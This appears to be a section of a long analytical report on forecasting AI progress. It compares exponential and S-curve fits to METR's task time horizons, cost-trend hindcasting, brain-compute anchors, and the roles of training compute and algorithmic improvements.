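Almost all of the 53 series measure cost or price, which has a natural unit. Farmer and Lafond warn, however, that a price series can understate progress when quality changes, as it did for television sets. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be the price of a fixed level of performance. The tests on costs provide no direct evidence of how predictable the best system's performance is. The choice of measure can matter even within one technology. From exploratory work, Farmer and Lafond suspect that production departs from exponential growth more systematically than cost does.

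The selection of technologies probably makes progress look more predictable than it was. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 series, chosen mainly because data were available, and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over the full record, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the time could not have applied that filter, because it uses later data. Most of the series come from published experience curves, which researchers are more likely to draw for products that improved. The sample is also narrow, with 39 of the 53 remaining technologies classed as chemicals and only four as hardware.

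These results also leave open whether AI will follow an exponential or an S-curve. Farmer and Lafond tested models with a constant rate of improvement and several kinds of noise, and did not report testing S-curves. Their method is most useful for judging how uncertain to be about an extrapolated trend.

This hindcasting procedure is of limited use for AI because capability records are short. A capability series with eight yearly values would allow three hindcasts, compared with 528 for transistors. Many of the cost series also have only 15 or 20 yearly values, but pooling made up for that, and there are not dozens of independent capability series to pool.

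The cost data do suggest a rough error band. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, and Farmer and Lafond fitted two formulas to this relation:

K = 0.02 + 0.76 · |μ|

K = e^(−0.68) · |μ|^0.72

A quantity that doubles every seven months, as METR first found for its time horizon, grows by about 1.19 a year in logarithms. This is faster than any of the 53 costs fell, so applying the formulas to it means extrapolating beyond their data. The first formula gives a yearly shock of 0.92 and the second gives 0.57. The trend predicts 35-fold growth over three years. With six past yearly changes and no autocorrelation, the typical error in that forecast is a factor of between 3 and 7 in either direction, so the forecast level would typically arrive between one and one and a half years early or late. Autocorrelation of 0.63 would widen the factor to between about 4.5 and 11.

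## Exponential and S-shaped fits to AI task length

METR's time horizon measures AI capability directly, so forecasters can fit a curve to it without a theory of how transistor counts or internet adoption relate to AI. METR finds that the time horizon is growing exponentially, but three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued in February 2026 that an S-curve fits the same data and that growth has already passed the curve's midpoint. METR has since measured several stronger models, so both curves can now be tested against newer data.

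### How METR builds the series

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. To find a task's length, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR lacked usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate for those. METR then runs each AI model on every task, usually six times, and fits this formula to the results:

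p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β determines how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. This curve is logistic in task length, not in time. METR then plots the logarithm of h for the leading models against their release dates and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

The horizon describes the difficulty of a task, and METR (2026) warned in January against reading it as the time an AI can work on its own. The horizon also averages over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

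### Doubling times on two sets of tasks

In January 2026, METR replaced its original 170 tasks with a set of 228. The table lists the doubling times in days, with 95% confidence intervals where METR published them.

| Models released | 170 tasks | 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 197 |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The first row hardly changes, partly because METR kept the old estimates for models from before 2023. In the other rows, growth looks faster on the new tasks. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. METR thinks the difficulty of the new tasks is probably distributed slightly differently. The doubling time therefore depends partly on which tasks are used, although both sets show faster growth in recent years.

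In March METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, the part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme parameter values. According to METR (2026), the correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. At a doubling time of 89 days, a 20% cut is equivalent to about a month of growth.

A shortage of long tasks is a bigger problem. The larger set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR timed people on only five of them. METR (2026) described even the larger set as nearly saturated in its February progress report.

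In November, Kinniment and colleagues published the update with much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. According to the report, the length of tasks that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

### The comparison with Moore's law

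Nguyen and Fithian note that The New York Times compared METR's chart to Moore's law in April 2026. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* compares the seven-month doubling time for task length with the two-year doubling time for transistors per chip.

The comparison with Moore's law conveys how fast the horizon has grown, but it is not evidence that the growth will last. Half a century of Moore's law is about 25 doublings. METR's original series, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, covers about 12 or 13 doublings at its average rate. The chip record therefore covers about twice as many doublings and many more years, and its shape is still in dispute.

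The units also differ. Nguyen and Fithian point out that a transistor count is a physical quantity, while a time horizon is a statistical estimate. Doubling the number of transistors means the same thing in any decade, but doubling the task length may be a larger step for an AI system at some points on the scale than at others.

### An S-curve with its midpoint in June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, used METR's original task set and the 15 models METR had labelled state of the art, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. They fitted an S-curve that starts from zero and put its midpoint at 6 June 2025. An earlier S-curve fit by METR had its midpoint far in the future. Ge and colleagues conclude that the data support plateauing growth about as well as exponential growth.

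They also say that the data alone cannot rule out either curve. The paper is meant to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, and its stated goal is "not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own".

They used mean squared error to score this curve, METR's exponential, and three versions of a second model, which is described below. The typical error in the table is the square root of that score.

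| Curve | What the fit matched | Mean squared error | Typical error (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | Horizons in minutes | 27.37 | 5.2 |
| Second model, S-curves | Success on each task | 203.69 | 14.3 |
| METR's exponential | Logarithms of horizons | 339.93 | 18.4 |
| Second model, splines | Success on each task | 511.80 | 22.6 |
| Second model, exponentials | Success on each task | 2,874.67 | 53.6 |

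All five scores measure errors in raw minutes, but Ge and colleagues fitted only the single S-curve to minimise that error. METR's line is fitted to minimise errors in the logarithm of the minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison "is not fair" for this reason.

The table shows that the fitting method strongly affects the scores. With its reasoning term close to zero, the exponential version of the second model reduces to a single exponential like METR's. If both fits had minimised the same error, the more flexible model would have scored at least as well, but its score is more than eight times worse. The single S-curve also scores better than the S-shaped version of the second model, even though that version includes the single S-curve as a special case.

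A rough refit gives a fairer comparison. METR has published horizons on the original tasks for at least eight of the 15 models, from 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 to 173 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Fitting both curves to these eight by minimising raw errors gives the exponential about twice the squared error of the S-curve, compared with twelve times in the published scores. The S-curve also has one more parameter. Its remaining lead comes mostly from the 2025 models, whose horizons rose almost linearly.

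The ranking reverses on a logarithmic scale because raw values give extra weight to the newest models. The refitted S-curve puts GPT-4's horizon at roughly 12 seconds, less than a twentieth of the measured value. On the raw scale, that error is only about five minutes, no worse than the curve's typical error. An exponential that starts at GPT-4's 5.4 minutes and doubles every 196 days reaches 174 minutes at the release of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, one minute from METR's estimate.

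### Base ability multiplied by reasoning

The second model gives a reason to expect a plateau. Since OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, developers have trained language models to reason through a problem in writing before answering. Ge and colleagues treat this as a separate technology that multiplies the ability of the base model:

h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r)

Here b is base ability and r is reasoning ability, both functions of the release date, and γ₁ and γ₂ set their weights. For models without reasoning, r is zero. In the preferred version, b and r both follow S-curves. The fitted midpoints are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this view, reasoning took over as the source of growth when base models slowed down, so growth would continue only if another technology of similar importance appeared.

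Jin and colleagues added their waves together, whereas here the waves multiply. A theorem in the paper describes what such a product does in a simplified case with k technologies:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

σ is a logistic curve that rises from 0 to 1, x is time, and α, which must be at least 2, is the gap between midpoints. The theorem divides the growth into three phases:

- Up to x = 0, f grows roughly as e^(kx), a pure exponential.
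- Between the first and last midpoints, it follows roughly exp(−(α/2) · (k − x/α)²).
- After the last midpoint, it stays between 1/4 and 1.

Each technology adds 1 to the growth rate while far below its midpoint and almost nothing once well past it. With two technologies, the growth rate is about 2 at first, then about 1, then close to 0. Growth can look exponential for long stretches even though every technology has a ceiling.

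But the growth rate of this product is always falling, while METR's doubling times have shortened. Growth can speed up in the model that Ge and colleagues fitted, because the 1 inside its brackets keeps reasoning from having much effect until r is large enough. So the theorem does not describe the fitted model exactly. The theorem's plateau also follows directly from the assumption that the number of technologies is fixed.

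The approach resembles Moore's in 1975, but Moore could measure chip area and line width separately. Ge and colleagues had to infer base and reasoning ability from the same 15 models, and they say their assumption that the two abilities multiply needs substantial work to validate.

### The implied ceiling and later models

Ge and colleagues do not give the ceiling of their single S-curve, but it must be twice the curve's height at its midpoint, 6 June 2025. METR's estimates on either side of that date are 94 minutes for o3, released in April, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. Interpolating between them gives 103 minutes at the midpoint, so the ceiling is about 205 minutes. The rough refit gives nearly the same number.

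The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), published two days after METR's March correction. The figures for Claude Mythos Preview come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which repeats them from a report in The Decoder.

| Model | Time horizon | 95% interval | Lower end, as a multiple of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours | 1.8–21 hours | 0.5 |
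| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | 1.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours | 2.5 |

METR's estimate for Opus 4.5, published in December 2025 before the paper appeared, uses the same tasks as the S-curve. The estimate is above the curve's fitted ceiling, but its interval is too wide to rule that ceiling out. Including this model in the fit would probably have raised the ceiling.

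The other two estimates come from the larger task set, on which GPT-5's horizon is 55% longer than on the smaller set. If the ceiling also rises by 55%, it reaches 5.3 hours, the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6. The interval for Mythos Preview starts well above that. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so METR could not say how far above 16 hours this model's horizon lay. But the ceiling could hold only if the true horizon were below the whole interval. Capability on these tasks did not level off at three, four or five hours.

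The second model is harder to refute. At its reasoning midpoint in June 2026, reasoning has reached half its ceiling and base ability more than half, so neither can more than double. Their combined ceiling is therefore less than four times the model's level at that point. Ge and colleagues found that this model and METR's trend give similar projections until about July 2026. Extrapolating from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at METR's original rate gives a horizon of about six hours in June, which puts the ceiling below about 24 hours. Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon came sooner than the model projected but would fit under that ceiling. A work-week horizon would exceed it, although that figure comes from a different task set and became public without a confidence interval.

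METR's seven-month exponential also did badly because it was too slow. According to Cotra, who works at METR, it implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of 2026. In January she forecast 24 hours for that date, with an 80% chance that the figure would be below about 40. Opus 4.6 reached half her forecast in February. Opus 4.6's result alone was not enough to distinguish between rates of growth. Starting from Opus 4.5 on the larger task set, a 196-day doubling time predicts about 7 hours for Opus 4.6 and an 89-day doubling time predicts 9.6 hours, both within the interval for its measured horizon.

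METR does not seem to have replied to Ge and colleagues. It generally responds to proposals for a logistic fit by saying that it has seen no evidence of a slowdown. A separate METR report, on the developer Anthropic, also provides evidence against a midpoint in mid-2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If growth had passed its midpoint in mid-2025, it should have slowed. However, Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers cannot check the estimate. METR also notes that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

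### What the October reanalysis changed

METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI system rises linearly with the logarithm of the task's length, ln t. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, dropped that assumption by replacing ln t with a flexible curve fitted to the data and shared by all AI models.

The fitted curve is close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is almost flat, so tasks of 5 and 25 minutes are about equally hard for an AI system. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

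Nguyen and Fithian fitted two versions, the second of which also estimates a difficulty for each task and allows for similar results across related tasks and repeated attempts. When an AI model attempts a task several times, it succeeds every time or fails every time in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent. Six attempts at a task therefore provide less information than six independent tests.

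On held-out tasks, both versions predicted success better than the straight-line formula on all 12 scores. The estimates changed most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era, and some moved outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, all the methods give nearly the same estimates. The comparison with the S-curve's ceiling depends on the newest models, so the reanalysis changes it little. The reanalysis has more effect on claims about growth in 2023 and 2024, when the leading models crossed the flat region.

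The method also gives each AI model an ability score that does not depend on converting difficulty into human time. After rescaling, these scores match the logarithms of METR's published horizons with an R² of 0.996, more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own time horizons do. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR's chart may in effect be plotting this ability rather than a strict time horizon. If so, the chart is still a good record of progress on the tasks, but its labels in minutes and hours are less reliable.

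Two proposed charts would accompany METR's. One plots each task's difficulty against its length, to show whether length predicts difficulty and whether equal steps along the length scale add the same difficulty throughout. The other plots the chance of success at fixed task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, against the release dates of AI models. There, the curves for 4-minute and 15-minute tasks lie close together because models that can do one can usually do the other.

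The available tasks end at about 30 hours, and difficulty may not rise with length in the same way beyond that. If very long tasks are all about equally hard, steady gains in ability will make the time horizon rise sharply. If difficulty rises more steeply, the horizon will level off like an S-curve even though progress has not slowed. Neither change would be much evidence about whether AI is approaching a limit.

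### A distant ceiling, and work outside the benchmark

Later measurements ruled out the single S-curve's ceiling within a few months. Data on transistor counts and internet users could not have ruled it out, because neither has a known relation to the length of tasks that AI can complete. A ceiling far above the present level would be harder to detect. If the horizon is 40 hours and will level off at 400, a logistic curve's relative growth rate is still 90% of its initial value. The doubling time would have lengthened only from 3.6 months to 4. METR's estimate of the doubling time for models since 2023 changed by more than that when METR switched task sets.

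The series also covers a narrow range of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use. METR reports similar exponential trends at very different levels. For tasks that involve understanding video, the time humans took was a poor predictor of AI success. Newsroom America reports that in one judgement task from the November update, METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful.

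OpenAI's figures for its own researchers suggest much shorter time horizons. The Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. METR's formula, applied to these shares, gives a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in the autumn. That implies a doubling time of about five months, though two data points are very little evidence for a trend.

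Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that benchmarks select for clear-cut tasks and greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The length of the horizon is stronger evidence for his view than its slow growth, because OpenAI warns that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If the tasks got harder, the success rates understate progress.

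The difference in level is large enough to dominate a forecast. If both trends continue, a time horizon that starts at a work week and doubles every 3.6 months would reach a month of work (160 hours) in about seven months. One that starts at OpenAI's two hours and doubles every five months would take about two and a half years.

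## Computing power as a driver of AI capability

A forecast based on hardware trends requires an explanation of why AI improves, while a curve fitted to task length does not. Most forecasters who use hardware trends assume that AI improves because developers train it with more computing power, or compute. If so, data on chips would be informative about AI in a way that data on internet users are not. The usefulness of chip data would depend on how much of the growth in compute comes from better chips and how much of the growth in capability comes from compute.

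### When hardware would match the brain

Early hardware forecasts estimated how fast the brain computes, then extrapolated the price of computing to find when an affordable machine would be as fast. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) put that date in the 2020s. Moravec argued that AI tends to improve at the same pace as researchers get access to faster hardware.

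Moravec estimates the brain's computing speed from the retina's in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998). The retina detects edges and motion at a million points about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

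Hardware that can perform 10¹⁴ operations per second is now cheap, at least in theory. According to Epoch AI, the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second (operations multiplied by the number of bits in each). At that rate, 10¹⁴ 8-bit operations per second cost about $570. In 1998, a supercomputer costing tens of millions of dollars ran at a few million MIPS, or a few trillion instructions per second. The $570 figure is based on theoretical peak performance and covers only the chip, but the hardware would still be cheap at several times that price.

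Moravec expected machine intelligence to come later than the hardware. In *Rise of the Robots*, he forecast that machines of this speed would start to rival human intelligence by 2050, so it is too early to judge the forecast.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil used a higher estimate of the brain's speed in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach this speed by about 2020, and a machine to pass the Turing test, by conversing in writing like a person, by 2029. At the end of 2025, $1,000 of AI chips was still too slow by a factor of about 110, or about 60 after adjusting his dollars for inflation. At recent rates of improvement, closing that gap would take another ten to twelve years. But language models already converse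 fluently, so a machine may pass the test at roughly the time Kurzweil predicted, without the hardware he thought it would need.

An error in the estimate of the brain's computing power has a fairly small effect on forecasts of when computers will match it. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his estimate in the 1970s was about 10¹² operations per second, a hundredth of his later figure. He had also found that the cost of transistors fell a hundredfold every decade, so the difference between the two estimates amounted to ten years of hardware progress.

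More seriously, these forecasts consider only the speed needed to run an intelligent program and ignore the computation needed to create it. According to Epoch AI, xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or FLOP, to train its Grok 4 model. A machine running at Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second would take about 160,000 years to perform that many.

Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020) estimated when someone could afford to train a model able to transform the economy. She assumed that running such a model would take as much compute as the brain uses, to within about a factor of ten, and then estimated the compute needed to train it. Her reference points, or anchors, ranged from the computation a brain performs in a few decades of life (about 10²⁴ FLOP) to the computation performed by all of evolution (about 10⁴¹ FLOP). She combined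 these estimates with projections of hardware prices, spending and algorithms to reach a median date of about 2050.

In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040. The original report assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute requirement every two to three years. Recent estimates are that the requirement falls three- to sixfold each year, or halves every five to eight months, which would make her dates considerably earlier. The anchors themselves have been less useful for forecasting. Grok 4's training used about 500 times the compute of the lifetime anchor without producing a system that can do everything an adult can, and the remaining range is too wide to suggest a date.

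### From the transistor to a trained model

In Cotra's method, several quantities connect transistors to capable models, and each grows at its own rate. Most of the growth rates below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026.

| Link | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | 1.29-fold | 1973–2013 |
| Speed of chips used for training | 1.41-fold | since 2018 |
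| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49-fold | 2023–2025 |
| Cost of training a leading model | 3.5-fold | recent years |
| Training compute of leading language models | 5-fold | since 2020 |
| Compute saved by better algorithms | 3- to 6-fold in most estimates | varies |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | 14 points | since September 2024 |

The density figure is Burg and Ausubel's 33-month doubling time. Epoch AI measured the speed of training chips separately. The last row is in points because a growth factor would be meaningless for an index with no natural zero.

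A quantity that doubles every two years, as in Moore's law, grows 1.41-fold a year. Growth factors multiply along the chain, so their logarithms add, and the share that one factor contributes is

ln 1.41 / ln 5 = 0.35 / 1.61 ≈ 22%

Moore's law at its usual pace therefore accounts for only about a fifth of the growth in training compute. If it had stopped in 2020 and the other sources of growth had continued, training compute would still have grown about 3.5-fold a year.

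The rest comes from using more chips for longer. The compute of a training run is the number of chips times their speed times the length of the run. In the leading models that Epoch AI analysed, chip speed grew 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and the length of the run 1.53-fold. On a logarithmic scale, larger clusters accounted for about 41% of the combined growth of these three factors, longer runs 33% and faster chips 27%. Total training compute grew 4.17-fold a year in this data set, which starts earlier than the one behind the fivefold figure.

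Estimating compute growth from spending gives nearly the same result. If the cost of training grows 3.5-fold a year and performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold, compute grows 5.2-fold, close to the measured 5. About three quarters of the growth then comes from higher spending.

Performance per dollar has grown unevenly. Epoch AI finds that it grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A curve fitted to the first 18 months would have badly underestimated the growth that followed. Average growth is steadier over a longer span. Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 was in 2016, which is growth of about 49% a year.

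The other sources of growth in training compute have limits unrelated to transistors. Epoch AI argues that training runs longer than about nine months do not make economic sense, and expects leading developers to reach that length around 2027. It estimates that runs are getting 1.4 times longer each year. If they stopped getting longer, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold, unless developers added chips faster to compensate.

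Total chip supply is another constraint. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, so their compute could grow faster than the total for a while as they took a larger share. If their compute grew fivefold a year while the world's grew 2.5-fold, their share would double every year and reach 100% in about two years. Epoch AI notes that producing chips faster would require dramatic economic changes, since spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

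### Why the time horizon might grow in proportion to compute

To use any of these series in a forecast, one needs a relation between compute and capability. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive one for METR's time horizon from two equations:

Y = F(A · C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Y is the 50% time horizon and C is training compute. A measures algorithm quality, so that doubling A has the same effect as doubling C. E is the compute developers use for experiments to find better algorithms. The exponent λ sets how much experiments help, and β sets how quickly good ideas become harder to find.

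The first equation implies that

g_Y = ε · (g_C + g_A)

where g stands for the growth rate of each quantity. The elasticity ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same.

Dividing the second equation by A shows that g_A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E grows steadily, this ratio rises while β · g_A is less than λ · g_E, so g_A rises toward the rate at which the two are equal. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that at present growth rates half of this adjustment takes only months.

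If training and experiments keep constant shares of a developer's total research and development (R&D) compute, both grow at the same rate as that total, g_R, and the result is

g_Y = ε · (1 + λ/β) · g_R

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates. That makes ε constant too, so F is a power law. If F remains a power law, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

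Whitfill and colleagues put ε at about 0.454 and use an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With those values, a tenfold increase in training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long if the algorithms don't change. A tenfold increase in R&D compute makes it about 7.7 times as long, because the extra experiments also improve the algorithms.

The result assumes that compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems take over researchers' work and improve algorithms ever faster on the same hardware. Whitfill and colleagues call the assumption contestable and say the model holds only until such a process begins. They also check what happens if human researchers matter. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. That check assumes that research labour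 keeps growing at the rate of human hiring, which would no longer hold if AI systems did much of the research.

Constant growth rates cannot show that experiments with more compute caused the algorithms to improve, because they are just as consistent with algorithms improving by a fixed factor each year for other reasons. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved about 3.5-fold a year, which on a log scale is nearly half of the combined growth from compute and algorithms. If that progress continued regardless of compute, halving the growth rate of compute would slow the horizon's growth by only about a quarter. Much of the disagreement about what happens in a compute slowdown is therefore about the second equation.

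### The test on Llama and Qwen models

The first equation is easier to test, because some developers release several models that differ in size but use almost the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues used two such families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. If F is a power law, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and the slope should be the same in both families.

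They estimated most horizons from scores on other benchmarks and measured Llama's directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. They fitted 30 data points with one shared slope and a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation left after accounting for the starting levels.

The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text. The ratio of data to model size therefore fell as the models got larger, whereas it has probably stayed closer to constant among the models METR measured. Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this by replacing each model's compute with the amount that would have achieved the same training result with an ideal balance of model size and data. The adjustment raised R² to 0.949.

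This is much better evidence than two rising trends over the same years. All the models in a family come from about the same date, so time cannot explain why the larger ones do better. The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of compute. But it includes only two families, and a curve whose slope falls as compute rises fits slightly better (R² = 0.972). Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the evidence decisive. The evidence also does not test the second equation, because each family used the same algorithms throughout.

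### Delays if compute slows down

The forecast multiplies future compute growth by the ratio of past horizon growth to past compute growth. Whitfill and colleagues based future compute on OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, as reported by The Information in September 2025, and assumed growth would stay at the 2029–2030 rate after that. In this scenario, compute growth follows its past trend until about 2028 and then slows.

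A one-month time horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability it arrives seven years later than the trend suggests. If each extra unit of compute helps less than the one before, as the curved fit implies, even a one-week horizon at 50% reliability arrives seven years late instead of two.

A slowdown delays distant milestones more than near ones because more of the progress they require comes after it begins. If the growth rate halves in 2028, a milestone expected in 2029 on the old trend arrives in 2030, but one expected in 2034 arrives in 2040.

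For comparison, Ho and colleagues extrapolated their capability score without modelling compute and forecast a horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028 (95% interval: 2.6 to 30 weeks). They call this forecast naive because it ignores what drives the trend. Both forecasts date from late 2025, so the large difference between them comes mainly from their assumptions about growth.

OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, according to Epoch AI, and its compute spending has been growing about threefold a year. With performance per dollar rising 1.49-fold a year, that would keep compute growing about 4.5-fold a year, with no slowdown yet.

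In the model, a higher level of spending matters much less than continued growth. If OpenAI spent twice as much as planned every year, the horizon would be about 1.85 times as long, a gain of only about six months at a seven-month doubling time. If growth halved in 2029 instead of 2028, every later milestone would arrive a year sooner.

But spending cannot triple every year for long. If it did so from $50 billion in 2026, it would reach $450 billion in 2028 and about $4 trillion in 2030, several times what the whole industry now invests in a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The larger plans therefore make a slowdown less likely before 2028, but not around 2030. They also include compute for serving customers, which the model leaves out.

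### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each numbered generation of GPT until GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, which came out five months earlier. GPT-5 still scores higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), at 150 compared with 137.6 for GPT-4.5, a gap that leading models normally take more than ten months to cover.

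The explanation is how OpenAI used the compute. Developers first train a language model to predict large amounts of text (pre-training), then train it further for particular kinds of work (post-training). Until 2024, pre-training typically used about 100 times as much compute as post-training. New methods for teaching models to reason then made post-training far more productive. As a rough illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training could match one with $200 million of pre-training.

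Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose a smaller model because it had neither the time nor the data to apply the new methods at GPT-4.5's scale. Competitors were also pressuring OpenAI to release something soon.

GPT-5 was one of several exceptions. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the leading models used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4. Fivefold annual growth would have led to 56 times as much by the end of that period. The models with the most compute kept to the fivefold trend, but they were often not the most capable. A series for the largest training runs therefore does not show how much compute the best models used, and Whitfill and colleagues' relation would give badly wrong results if applied to final training runs alone.

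Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training could not keep growing faster than the total compute budget. Developers were increasing post-training compute about tenfold every four months, and at that rate it would soon take up most of the budget.

### How fast algorithms improve

GPT-5 is one example of what better methods can do. Researchers measure algorithmic progress more generally by how much the compute needed to reach the same result falls each year. Their estimates range from about a threefold to about a sixtyfold reduction.

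The estimates vary widely partly because the studies measure different results. A 2024 study of language models by Ho and others covered only pre-training and found a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5-fold from time horizons, which also reflect post-training, with a 95% interval of about 2-fold to 37-fold. Using the ECI method, Ho and colleagues estimate a sixfold gain. They work out how much of the leading models' improvement came from more training compute and attribute the rest to better software.

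The highest estimates track catch-up progress by finding the smallest amount of compute that reached a fixed level of capability in each later year. Small models can improve very quickly by this measure, partly because developers use large models to generate their training data. Epoch AI points out that it is unclear whether the large model's compute should count as well. A small model that catches up in this way is not evidence that the best models could have used sixty times less compute.

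Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain by removing improvements from a small model one at a time. The improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold gain altogether. They estimate that the untested ones would contribute less than another factor of ten, for a total of less than a hundredfold. The gains also overlapped, so the combined improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain over an older design, rather than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate effects.

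Most of the missing gain depends on scale. The Transformer, introduced in 2017 and now the design behind today's language models, replaced an older type of network called the LSTM. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a better one. When the results are extrapolated to the largest models of 2023, the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data together account for 88%, on a logarithmic scale, of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

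An algorithm whose advantage grows with scale can make progress look continuous even when nobody invents anything new. Suppose that the compute saved by a new design grows by a factor of 1.5 with every tenfold increase in scale. If developers use five times as much compute each year, that one invention makes the measured saving grow by about a third a year. A study that compared each year's models only with earlier models of the same design would find no progress.

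The extrapolation is very long, since the experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and the largest Llama 3.1 has 405 billion. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right, some of what forecasters call algorithmic progress would stop without growth in compute. That would support a close link between compute and capability, though for a different reason than in Whitfill and colleagues' model.

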